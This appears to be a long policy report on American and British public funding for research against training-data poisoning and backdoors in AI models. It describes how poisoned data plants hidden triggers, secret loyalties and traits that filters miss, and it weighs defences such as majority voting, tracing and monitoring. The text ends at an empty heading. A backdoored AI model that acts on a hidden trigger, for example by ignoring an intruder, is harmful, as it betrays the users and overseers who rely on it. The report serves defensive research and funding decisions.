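Poisoning was a smaller part of GARD than suggested by the headline of an early news report, Nextgov's *The Pentagon Wants to Stop Enemies From 'Poisoning' AI*. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), said the programme would focus on attacks that manipulate a model's inputs. Each research team could choose to study poisoning, attacks on finished models, or both, so a team could complete the programme without working on training data.

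DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against whole classes of attack, and realistic tests to compare those defences. It refused to fund defences against only one attack. Researchers had been publishing defences that others soon defeated, and DARPA's officials described the field as "increasingly pessimistic". One promising defence was to train models on deliberately altered inputs, but it worked only against the type of alteration used in training, so a sticker might still fool a model trained to ignore tiny changes in brightness.

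Every team had to defend models that classify still images and also work on audio, video or both. The planned tests varied how much the attacker knew, from every parameter of the model to almost nothing. DARPA barred any organisation that built defences from also running the tests. Proposals were due in April 2019, so a 48-month programme could not have ended before the spring of 2023. Intel, which led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, described its project as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort.

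One rule made GARD's tests easier for defences than real attacks would be. Teams could use any attack that other researchers had published, including during the programme, but could not develop new ones. A real attacker can read about a defence and design an attack to get around it, so a defence that stops every published attack may still fail.

### Tools for testing defences

In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced that GARD researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research had released four resources that anyone could use:

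- Armory is a virtual testbed that runs defences against known attacks in set scenarios. Researchers can alter a scenario to see whether the results hold.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library of attacks and defences, which Armory uses. It covers poisoning as well as adversarial examples and attempts to extract a model or its training data.
- APRICOT is a set of images for testing whether printed patches can fool systems that locate objects.
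- A self-study collection from Google contains "test dummies", defences known to be broken, so that researchers can practise finding out why they fail.

ART and Armory are the most relevant to poisoning. With tools like these, the depot in the earlier example could plant stickers in a copy of its own training pictures, train a model with a defence in place, and measure clean accuracy and attack success rate. It could then repeat the test with a different sticker size or colour. This matters because, according to DARPA, researchers often believe that a defence works against many attacks and then find that a minor variation of an attack defeats it.

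ART existed before GARD, which paid to extend it. DARPA's web page for the programme, *GARD*, lists the tools but doesn't report how many teams studied poisoning or how well any defence withstood it. The tools are better evidence that GARD made defences easier to test than that it made models harder to poison.

A later DARPA programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build a red team that attacks AI in military systems under realistic conditions. It is closer to testing equipment before use than to research on new defences.

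### How AI Forge works

AI Forge began with a recommendation in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan called for DARPA to lead a programme with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Science Foundation. The programme would cover interpretability (understanding how models reach their answers), control (keeping AI systems within the limits their operators set) and adversarial robustness, which includes resistance to poisoning.

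In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. The workshop produced a list of 15 research challenges, five for each of three subjects, which DARPA published in June as *AI Forge*. DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit, which is a version of the market-failure argument.

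In a request for information, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the agency said it expected to fund several projects a year. DARPA received nearly 130 responses. The forum's website, in GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, explains how the first round worked:

1. Each university could submit one five-page proposal addressing one challenge.
2. Riverside Research, the organisation that runs the forum, passed the proposals to a governing council.
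3. The council invites some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then selects the winners.
4. Riverside negotiates contracts, and each winning team has 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results.

Funding in the first round was limited to $1.5 million per project, including salaries and overheads but not cloud computing. DARPA expects universities to release their results under a permissive open-source licence, which fits the argument for public funding better than a scheme in which the participating companies keep the results.

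DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards by late November 2026. The first round had closed by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, but the forum's website at that time listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. A project that started then and ran for the full 12 months would not finish until late August 2027, so for now AI Forge can be judged only on its design.

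### The challenge on poisoned training data

The first challenge under adversarial robustness is "Resilience to Training Data Compromise". DARPA considers it "likely intractable" to guarantee that data collected from across the internet is clean. It therefore wants researchers to assume that some poison will get in and to limit the damage. It suggests three approaches: provably limiting how much any part of the data can influence a model, training models in ways that resist poison, and testing a model's behaviour for backdoors when nobody can find the poison.

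The premise is reasonable for web data, because a filter would have to be very accurate. It is weaker for post-training data, because there is less of it and developers can choose each item. DARPA also warns of a small, constant number of malicious files that are "statistically undetectable". The 250-document experiment supports the claim that the number is constant, but its documents contained gibberish that a filter could easily have caught. Researchers have not yet shown that so few documents would be enough if they all looked innocent.

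DARPA asks applicants to state which attacks they are defending against. An attacker may spread crude poisoned data across the web or use an algorithm to optimise each poisoned example, and may target pre-training, post-training or the stage between them. A defence that works well against one of these attacks could have no effect on another.

### A defence by majority vote

Researchers can use a simple voting scheme to put a provable limit on the influence of poisoned data. In this invented example, the parcel depot divides its 10,000 training pictures into 101 slices of about 99 pictures each. It assigns each picture to a slice according to the picture's cryptographic fingerprint, so adding a picture affects only one slice. It then trains a separate model on each slice. All 101 models vote on whether to pass or inspect each new parcel, and the depot follows the majority.

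A planted picture can affect only the model trained on its slice. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning answer to the other one, which narrows the gap by two votes. If the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the other has $n_2$, then changing $p$ slices cannot change the result as long as

$$2p < n_1 - n_2$$

Suppose 80 models vote to inspect a parcel and 21 vote to pass it. The gap is 59 votes, so the majority can tolerate 29 poisoned slices, which would at worst change the vote to 51 to 50. With 30, the vote could become 50 to 51, and the parcel would pass.

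The depot can use this rule without knowing which slices are poisoned. If the vote is 80 to 21 and no more than 29 slices contain poison, clean data would have produced the same answer. The guarantee holds whatever the trigger looks like, so nobody has to find it. But it covers only the effect of the poison, so if models trained on clean data would have got the parcel wrong, the vote will be wrong too.

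The guarantee would not have protected the depot from the attacker in the earlier example, who planted 100 pictures. Assignment by fingerprint would put these in about 64 of the 101 slices. An attacker who knew the rule could make tiny changes to each picture until nearly every slice had one. The vote might still be correct, since a model that has seen only one sticker may not learn the backdoor, but the depot could not be sure.

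Using more slices does not always help, because each model then has fewer pictures to learn from and makes more mistakes. The votes in this table are invented:

| Slices | Pictures in each | Vote on one parcel | Poisoned slices tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 909 | 10 to 1 | 4 |
| 101 | 99 | 80 to 21 | 29 |
| 1,001 | 10 | 521 to 480 | 20 |

The problem is much worse for language models. To tolerate 250 poisoned documents in 250 different slices, a developer would need at least 501 models, and they would all have to agree. The largest models in the 250-document experiment learned from 260 billion tokens. Split among 501 models, that is about 520 million tokens each. At the experiment's ratio of text to model size, this is enough for a model of only 26 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of the smallest model in the experiment.

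An essay is also harder to vote on than a parcel. The models could vote on one word at a time, but the guarantee would then have to hold for every word. If each word had an independent 99 per cent chance of winning by a wide enough margin, the guarantee would cover the whole of a 100-word answer only about 37 per cent of the time.

Voting is more promising for fine-tuning a model for a narrow job. A company that buys examples from nine suppliers could fine-tune nine copies of a model, one on each supplier's data. If seven copies gave one answer and two gave another, no two dishonest suppliers could have changed the result. But all nine copies would start from the same pre-trained model, and a backdoor in that model could affect every vote.

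### Resistant training and behaviour tests

DARPA's second approach, training that resists poisoning, would not require hundreds of models. A lower learning rate, for example, made GPT-3.5 Turbo harder to poison. A developer could also cap how far any one training example can move the model's parameters.

A model learns rare facts in much the same way as it learns a backdoor. A few hundred web pages may contain almost everything written about an uncommon disease or a small town. A training method that keeps a model from learning a backdoor from 250 poisoned documents may also keep it from learning about the disease from 250 accurate ones. Anyone proposing such a method should measure how much rare knowledge the model loses as well as how well it resists poisoning.

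The third approach, behaviour tests, takes up the problem that TrojAI did not solve for language models. TrojAI's researchers had to judge a finished model without its history, so an AI Forge team might do better if a developer cooperated. The developer could compare copies saved at different stages of training. If a later copy responds strangely to a phrase and an earlier one doesn't, the developer knows roughly when the model learned the response and which data to search, but someone must first think to try the phrase.

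### Models that keep learning

Another challenge concerns continual learning, in which a model keeps updating itself from new data while in use. DARPA argues that periodic retraining is often too slow in a conflict and that the benefits of continual learning outweigh its risks. The main risk is that an enemy who can influence the data a system receives can keep poisoning it for as long as it is in service.

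Slow poisoning is hard to notice. Suppose a drone's classifier updates every day, and an alarm sounds if its accuracy on a fixed test falls by more than one percentage point from the day before. An attacker who lowers accuracy by 0.2 points a day could reduce it by 18 points in 90 days without setting off the alarm. Comparing each day's model with the original would catch the attack on the sixth day. But the original may be a poor baseline after the seasons change or the enemy buys new vehicles, and neither comparison would reveal a backdoor that doesn't affect test accuracy.

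DARPA therefore wants methods that can distinguish an attack from a genuine change in conditions, and that can remove the effects of bad data without retraining the whole model. Operators can already remove these effects slowly. If an operator discovers on day 90 that the data from day 10 was poisoned, it can restore the copy of the model saved on day 9 and repeat the updates from days 11 to 90, provided it has kept the daily copies and data. A new method would have to be much faster, and the operator would need some evidence that the method had removed all the effects of the poison.

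DARPA doesn't compare continual learning with the compromise of retraining a model every night and testing it before use. That might be quick enough for an intelligence analyst's tool, but not for a drone facing a new kind of jamming. Researchers could usefully find out how many military systems need to learn faster than people can check them.

### Measuring resistance

The last robustness challenge is to develop measurements that officials can rely on when deciding whether to approve a system. DARPA wants agreed categories of attack, common measures of performance against attackers who adapt, and tests that others can repeat. This closely resembles GARD's 2019 aim of testing defences in realistic scenarios. GARD's tests involved images, sound and video, but the field has changed since then, and AI Forge has to deal with language models and agents that use other software.

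A benchmark shows how often a defence stopped the attacks tried against it. An official approving a weapon would rather know how much poisoned training data the system can withstand. The voting scheme gives a limit of that kind, but only for simple decisions and usually with some loss of accuracy. For most systems, officials will have to rely on benchmarks for some time, so they need to know who designed the attacks and whether those people had studied the defence first.

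### Can one year be enough?

Short projects have advantages in this fast-changing field. DARPA planned GARD more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, around models that classify images and sounds. AI Forge calls for proposals every six months and funds projects that last up to a year. In *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), the programme's manager contrasts this six-month cycle with rigid government purchasing that takes years. If an idea fails, DARPA loses perhaps $1.5 million and can fund something else.

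A year is long enough for a well-defined experiment. A team could test whether voting among fine-tuned models withstands dishonest suppliers, or repeat the 250-document experiment with a more harmful behaviour. But a year is probably too short to show that a defence lasts. TrojAI's organisers needed several rounds over several years to learn that detectors often failed on the next round's models. A team that finishes after 12 months may never face an attacker who has studied its defence.

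Teams can apply again in later rounds, but their subject may no longer be on the agenda. By late November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed nine challenges for the second round under four headings, and training-data compromise was no longer named among them. It may still fit under a broader challenge about keeping AI secure "through compromise and disruption", but a university that hired a researcher in June to work on poisoning would have had reason to worry.

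The programme also has little money for the number of challenges it covers. If DARPA funded five projects a year on five different challenges, ten of the original 15 would get no funding. At $1.5 million each, the five projects would cost $7.5 million, excluding computing. By comparison, DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* gives a figure of more than $2 billion for the agency's investment in AI through its AI Next campaign, which began in 2018.

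Each university is also limited to one proposal per round, so Purdue, which built several of TrojAI's best detectors, could propose a project on poisoning only by giving up every other challenge in that round. National laboratories and federally funded research centres can't take part, which excludes Sandia and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, two of the organisations that built and ran TrojAI's tests. Marge includes shared testing infrastructure in the plan. If that infrastructure kept hidden test models from one round to the next, it could make up for some of what the short projects lack, because later teams could attack earlier teams' defences.

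### What the companies bring

University researchers need the companies' help most for experiments on large models. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens would cost roughly $28,000, assuming each chip costs $2 an hour and does 400 trillion useful calculations a second. A university could afford several such runs. If the amount of training text grows in step with the model, the cost rises with the square of the model's size. At 5 trillion parameters, a single run would cost about $4 billion, so only a company that was training such a model anyway could test a defence on it.

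AI Forge offers researchers cloud computing and credits for using commercial models. The credits would help researchers test how models behave, but they don't allow them to poison a model's pre-training data and study the effect. For that, a company would have to train a model for the researchers or share the results of its own experiments. The programme would be much more valuable for research on poisoning if it secured either of these.

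The companies' influence on the agenda is harder to assess. They helped write the challenges, and Marge's diagram shows them as a scientific advisory board. However, the governing council, led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation, approves the projects. DARPA told universities that company representatives might see their responses to its request for information. On its programme page, it tells companies that taking part will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems, so they would have a say in how others test their products.

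Companies know a lot about where their models fail, and researchers who never talk to them may solve problems that don't arise in practice. But a company could steer public money towards work it would otherwise have paid for, or away from a test that might embarrass it. The first list is somewhat reassuring because it included tests for backdoors, which could reveal faults in the companies' own models, and a challenge that might have led to stricter certification.

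DARPA reduced 15 challenges to nine and gave most of them broader names, which may explain why training-data compromise was dropped from the second list. The omission still looks concerning, and DARPA could clarify it by publishing who proposed each change and why. It could also name the eight companies at the January workshop, which its report describes only as leading developers.

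## Public funding in Britain

Like DARPA, the British government pays outside organisations to do research, but it also employs scientists who run experiments themselves, sometimes with the companies whose models they test. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute ran many of the tests in the 250-document experiment, so some of the money has clearly gone to research on poisoning. The amount is much harder to determine because the main budget figures aren't divided by subject.

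### A laboratory with intelligence partners

The government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO cyber defence conference in November 2024. LASR (2024) reported £8.2 million in funding from the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for national security work. Sims, writing in a security trade magazine, puts the first round at £8.22 million and describes the model as "catalytic", meaning the government pays first and invites companies to add money.

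The government partners include GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), the National Cyber Security Centre, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, the Foreign Office and the AI Security Institute. The research partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. A company called Plexal provides consultancy and workspace.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* describes the lab's mission as reducing risks "to and from AI". Poisoning is a risk to AI, while criminals using chatbots to write malware are a risk from it. LASR could spend nearly all its money on risks from AI and still fulfil that mission. The work closest to poisoning is at Oxford, where a cyber security centre is studying risks in AI supply chains, according to the University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security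 research*. Those supply chains could include models and datasets bought from third parties.

The Turing Institute helped run the 250-document experiment and is a partner in LASR, but this doesn't show that LASR funded any of it. To judge what LASR has done about poisoning, an outsider would need a list of its projects and papers by subject. Even that list might be incomplete, since an intelligence agency has good reason not to disclose weaknesses in models it uses.

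*UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*, a trade press article published when LASR launched, said that the AI Security Institute "seems to cover a lot of the same ground". The two do overlap, but LASR has the advantage of putting intelligence agencies in touch with university researchers, who could test defences against the methods that foreign groups use.

### The AI Security Institute's budget and staff

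The institute is far larger than LASR. Its parent department, the science department DSIT, planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The department intended the lower amount to maintain the institute's current operations, but inflation would reduce its value every year. The four-year total of £240 million was about 0.4 per cent of the department's planned research spending.

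The government has since promised another £120 million. If the institute spends all of it by March 2030, its budget for the four years will rise by half, to £360 million.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Poisoning is one of many subjects they study. Others include how well chatbots persuade people and how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. DSIT's plan gives only one figure a year for the whole institute, so it doesn't show how many people work on poisoning.

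### Three sets of grants

The institute also pays outside researchers, through three schemes:

| Scheme | Total | Size of each grant | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £4 million | Up to £200,000 | Risks from using AI in infrastructure and public life |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | Security and misuse of AI |
| Alignment Project | £27 million, partly from companies and charities | £50,000 to £1 million | Making AI do what people intend |

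The AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists the projects the institute chose from more than 300 applications in the first scheme. None of the 20 titles mentions poisoning or backdoors. Coventry University is studying the risks of training self-driving cars on AI-generated data, which concerns bad training data but not necessarily an attacker. A University of Nottingham project on how to investigate AI safety incidents could help with suspected poisoning cases. The titles are imperfect evidence, because a project on the safety of AI agents, for example, could include a backdoor experiment that its title doesn't mention.

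The AI Security Institute's *Grants* emphasises attackers who try to get around a model's safeguards as a subject for the Challenge Fund, though applicants may propose others. The institute also asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This condition could help keep public funding from replacing private money, but every applicant has an incentive to say they meet it.

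The Alignment Project is the largest scheme and has the least obvious connection with poisoning. In *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute says its concern is AI systems that may themselves attempt harmful actions. A model with a planted secret loyalty would be such a system, so a method for restraining such systems could work whether an attacker or an accident of training caused the problem.

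One of the 60 projects deals directly with where data comes from. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a grant to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is designing a system that tracks the provenance and trustworthiness of web data, partly so that a model can separate fact from opinion. The system might give little weight to a page planted on an unknown site, but it would have more trouble with a false edit to Wikipedia, or with a respected site whose domain name had expired and been registered by someone else.

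Researchers can't count on the scheme continuing. When the institute announced the 60 grants in February 2026, it said the next round would open that summer. It now says on its website that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A university team seeking several years of funding for work on backdoors would face much the same uncertainty as under AI Forge, whose list of challenges changes.

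### The October 2026 package

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced a large package of spending on AI. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put it at £600 million, and Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. The items that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists under "AI Security" come to £415 million:

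| Item | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting biological threats and developing treatments |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing models, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Using AI to find security flaws in infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents to improve cyber defences |

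The package also supports British companies, for example by adding £60 million to a state fund that invests in AI firms. This support probably explains part of the gap between £415 million and the totals reported in the press.

The Treasury doesn't mention poisoning or training data in its descriptions of the four security items. The institute's £120 million is the most likely source of money for work on training-data attacks, since the institute has studied them before. A company with a tool for detecting backdoors might apply to the Cyber Shield's £25 million fund for British AI and security innovators, but the Shield's main purpose is to use AI for defence, not to protect AI systems from attack.

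The vulnerability centre could help indirectly, because its tools might find flaws that a poisoned coding assistant had put into the software of, for example, a British water company. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that in earlier pilots, AI helped to identify and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. But repairing the water company's software wouldn't reveal that the assistant was poisoned, and the assistant would go on writing flawed code for other customers.

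Much of the package will also create new targets for poisoning. An agent that guards a government network could contain a backdoor that makes it ignore one intruder. A model that looks for dangerous diseases could have learned to overlook one. The largest new body, the AI Biosecurity Lab, will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in computing, model credits and other support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives the lab's remit as biological threats, so research on poisoning would fit only where it protected the lab's own models.

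Two plans that the government announced on 12 October may matter more for poisoning than most of this money. The first is to look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. A developer that found planted documents before releasing a model would have had a near miss, and reporting it would provide better evidence than most of the cases known so far. However, the government is considering this as part of a law on essential services such as hospitals and utilities and hasn't settled the details, so any duty to report might not cover AI developers.

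The second plan is to support AI verification, which means checking companies' claims about how they developed and tested their systems. Claims about the origin of training data would be natural to check. The government promised details in the coming months.

### State scientists and outside grants

The British institute and the American programmes differ in how quickly they can start work, which models they can use, how much they depend on companies and how much they publish.

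An institute with its own staff should be quicker, because its scientists don't have to win a competition before they begin. British grants can also be quick. The Challenge Fund, which offers grants of at most £200,000, aims to give applicants a decision about ten weeks after they first apply. The larger Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch in July 2025 to its first awards. AI Forge had apparently named no winners about five months after its launch, and TrojAI took at least seven months from its call for proposals to the start of research. The size of a grant may therefore affect its speed as much as the country does. A proper comparison would need the start and finish dates of the institute's own projects.

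The institute's clearest advantage is its access to large models. It says its staff have "priority access to top models", and in October its scientists were evaluating the newest ones after working with developers and the US government. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Researchers with Alignment Project grants can get cloud computing and credits for commercial models, much as university teams do under AI Forge.

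But research on poisoning also requires training models, which is expensive. Under the assumptions used earlier for AI Forge, training a 70-billion-parameter model once would cost roughly $810,000, or about £620,000 at $1.30 to the pound. A model that size is about five times as large as the largest in the 250-document experiment. The institute could train three poisoned models and a clean one for about 4 per cent of a £60 million annual budget, but the largest Challenge Fund grant wouldn't cover one run. Training a 5-trillion-parameter model once would cost about 50 times the institute's annual budget, so British scientists would depend on a company to study models that large, just as American professors do.

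That dependence makes the institute's independence hard to judge. The state pays its staff, and companies can't cut its budget, but it needs their cooperation to study their most advanced models. A researcher from Anthropic ran the largest training experiments in the 250-document study. The finding was not good publicity for AI developers, which is some evidence that Anthropic didn't shape it in its own interest. It is weaker evidence about the partnership as a whole, because outsiders can't see which experiments a company declined to join.

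Companies also help to pay for the institute's grants. The government announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* confirms that OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back the project. The institute says expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Readers could judge how much influence the companies gained by contributing if the institute also published who sat on the board and whether the companies had any say in the choice of proposals.

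TrojAI was more independent on this point, because it didn't rely on AI companies for its test models or scores. This independence meant working with small models, mostly of older types. AI Forge is somewhere between the two, since companies help set its agenda but public agencies take the lead in choosing projects.

TrojAI was also the most open programme, as it published its models and ran a public leaderboard. DARPA expects AI Forge's universities to release their work as open source. The British institute and its partners published the 250-document paper without its code or data, so other laboratories have to rebuild the experiment before they can check it or try a defence on the same models.

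## What to fund first

TrojAI has ended, AI Forge no longer lists training-data compromise among its challenges, and Britain hasn't said how much of its new money will go to research on poisoning. An agency that wants to fill the gap can consult several published lists of priorities, which differ a good deal, partly because they were written to answer different questions.

### The competing lists

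Reese and colleagues, who worked on TrojAI, say the programme left work to do on audio and speech models, language models with more than 7 billion parameters, reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) and agents. TrojAI covered some of these slightly and others not at all, largely because of timing. The programme could begin serious work on large language models only after Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers in 2023. Attackers now have a new target in the working that a reasoning model produces before its answer, and a poisoned agent could do harm without anyone approving its actions. Reese and colleagues also want a theory of why some backdoors are harder to find than others, and removal methods with guarantees.

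Starting from the threat, Banerjee and Aarne recommend red-team exercises, voluntary NIST standards, the information-sharing centre and three research programmes. The programmes would work on detecting subverted models, securing the computers used to train models, and controlling models that nobody fully trusts. The detection programme would build on TrojAI by setting teams that poison models against teams that inspect them. Its researchers would look for internal mechanisms that exist only in backdoored models and study how innocent-looking data can instil a secret loyalty. They would also look for ways to use training to remove backdoors that nobody has found, so that the defender could act after the attacker.

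The three priorities in Kraprayoon's memo for the Federation of American Scientists are understanding the unexpected abilities that models develop as they grow, securing AI hardware and infrastructure, and preparing for a world with many interacting agents. The memo does not name poisoning. Poisoning could fit under infrastructure, which includes the integrity of supply chains, but an agency could follow the memo closely without funding any work on it.

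The memo resembles a survey that Kraprayoon co-wrote, published a month earlier, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI research from 1 to 5 on how far solving an area's problems would reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage), and again on whether another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. They multiplied the two averages to give each area a score out of 25.

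The top-ranked area, research on how abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25), but only three people rated its importance. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, it would have dropped to third. With 105 areas and so few respondents, the exact order means little. A more useful result is that the experts considered eight areas important but too hard for $10 million, including supply-chain integrity and access control. Small grants for that kind of work may achieve very little.

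The newest ranking, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), comes from RAND, the security company Irregular and several other organisations. It draws on consultations with more than 20 experts and ranks areas by importance and by cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI came first for importance, and a library of trusted security tools and guidance came first for cost-effectiveness. None of the ten most important areas is specifically about poisoning, though auditing AI companies and sharing incident reports would both help against it. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that many of the most important items are also among the hardest to carry out.

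At the National Science Foundation's request, the US National Academies held a two-day workshop in April 2026, "Securing AI Systems: New Challenges and Research Priorities". The agenda, National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), includes sessions on threats, agents, testing and adapting older security methods, but none devoted to poisoning. The workshop is to produce a paper on research priorities and gaps, according to D'Amico (2026), in *Securing AI Systems*. In August the project's web page, National Academies' *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, still described the paper as in progress. The foundation awarded $250,000 for the workshop and paper, according to NSF's *EAGER*. A National Academies report published in June, which Galvin (2026) summarises in *AI Will Elevate Near Term Cybersecurity Risks*, comes from a separate project on AI's effect on cybersecurity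 in general.

### Five questions for any proposal

A funder can ask the same five questions about each kind of work. How much harm could it prevent? How likely is it to succeed? Would companies neglect it without public money? How soon could anyone use the results? Would the results still be useful if nobody ever poisoned an important model? The last question is especially important here because there is still no confirmed case of a hidden backdoor harming users of a commercial language model.

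The scores below are rough judgements based on the evidence so far, with 3 the most favourable.

| Work | Harm | Progress | Neglect | Speed | Value without an attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercises | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| Monitoring and restricting models in use | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Detectors for small, specialised models | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Tracing bad behaviour to training data | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
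| Detectors for large language models | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Better filters for web data | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Theory of hard-to-find backdoors | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The scale is too coarse for a one-point difference to matter. The order also depends on how soon the funder needs results. Without the speed column, red-team exercises still lead with 11, but monitoring, both kinds of detector and tracing all tie on 9. An agency that needs protection within two years should therefore rank large-model detectors low, but one that can wait ten years has no reason to mark them down for speed.

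### Cleaning data, inspecting models or tolerating poison

Filters score poorly mainly because developers already build them and have good reason to keep them secret. Recent attacks also make progress look doubtful. Banerjee and Aarne report that in one attack, Phantom Transfer, a language model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another kind of attack, the inductive backdoor, the training data contains neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The model learns both by generalising from other examples, so a filter that searches for either will find nothing.

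Tracing is a narrower problem. An investigator starts with a particular bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and looks for the training examples that caused it. Banerjee and Aarne consider this more tractable than general filtering because there may be only a small number of truly catastrophic behaviours to check. Someone has to suspect the behaviour first, but developers could use the same tools to find the source of a factual error or a leaked address, so the work would have some value even without an attack.

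Good records would help trace poisoned data and cost less than a new detection method. One known attack works only through model-generated data. A model with a hidden trait writes text unrelated to that trait, and a second model trained on the text picks up the trait, but only if both models come from the same original. A developer that records which model wrote each synthetic example could therefore identify the risky examples without having to detect the poison in them.

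Inspecting the finished model scores high for harm because it could, in principle, catch poison from any source. It scores low for progress because of TrojAI's experience with language models. Tolerating poison underlies AI Forge's original challenge and much of the work on monitoring. Monitoring has some support from the O'Brien survey, where oversight of agents came fourth, with nine ratings for each question, more than any other area in the top five. It loses a point for harm because it does little for an intelligence analyst whose tool merely gives a wrong estimate.

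On this evidence, public money should go to monitoring and tracing before it goes to filters. An exception is a public set of test data for comparing filters, because no single developer has much reason to build one for its rivals.

### Small models or large ones

TrojAI's detectors for small models already work well on familiar types, so the remaining task is to make them dependable. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors still worked when a model's design or source data changed, but were extremely sensitive to how long its developers had trained it and how fast it learned. A sensible next project would test the detectors on the classifiers that agencies buy. It would be fairly cheap and would show within a year or two whether their scores stay high outside the competition.

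A model that does a simple job can still be hard to inspect. Reese and colleagues observed that attackers had more room to hide a backdoor in very large networks doing simple tasks. An agency that uses a general chatbot to sort its post has to inspect a very large model, even though the task is simple.

Checking large models for poisoning requires methods that don't rely on comparing them with hundreds of similar models. One of TrojAI's more successful attempts trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect "teacher", then compared their parameters statistically. Poisoned teachers differed from their students in ways that clean ones did not. Nobody knows whether this would work on a leading commercial model, and training even one student for such a model would be expensive. Still, it would be a better starting point than scaling up weight analysis, which TrojAI found less effective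 on larger models.

The case for funding work on audio is stronger than its absence from most lists suggests. Audio models can be small enough for a university to train many of them, and no one has properly tested TrojAI's methods on audio. Agents and reasoning models deserve more money because more people now depend on them, but work on them will take longer.

### Tools for now or theory

A theory of backdoors would be most valuable if it helped agencies decide what not to fund. Reese and colleagues mention cryptographically secure trojans. In one version, the trigger works like a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding the trigger by trying inputs would then be about as hard as forging the signature. If theorists could show that attackers can plant such backdoors in ordinary language models by poisoning training data alone, governments could stop looking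 for a universal scanner and spend the money on controlling who trains the models.

That result may never come, and a theorem about a simplified model might not apply to a real one. But a few professors and doctoral students working on theory need little computing power, so an agency could support them for years at a small fraction of the cost of a detection programme. The low total in the table is a reason to keep the grants small rather than refuse them.

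Kraprayoon suggests matching the funding method to the maturity of the technology: small, fast grants for basic research, DARPA or IARPA programmes for ambitious projects, and advance promises to buy where the goal is clear. Kraprayoon also recommends prizes, as does the America First Policy Institute in its paper on AI agents. A prize would suit a detector, since the sponsor can test entries on models the entrants haven't seen and pay only for success. It would be a poor way to fund theory, because nobody can say beforehand what a winning theorem would look like.

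### Open competitions or classified work

TrojAI's results support open competition. When its test teams combined detectors from different research groups, the combination did better than any built from a single group's detectors. A secret programme with one contractor would lose that variety. An open competition also lets outsiders find mistakes in the test.

However, attackers can also study whatever defenders publish. Software companies therefore usually keep a flaw secret until they have a repair ready. At the workshop Musser and colleagues described, participants disagreed about whether this makes sense for AI, whose flaws may have no complete repair. One thought the lack of a repair justified more secrecy. Another argued that users should know about such flaws so they could protect themselves.

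A programme could publish its methods, average results and retired test models while keeping its current test models secret. Weaknesses found at named companies should also be classified, at least until the companies have dealt with them. The case for keeping a detector's overall failure rate secret is much weaker, because buyers need that figure to decide how much to trust a scan.

### Red-team exercises

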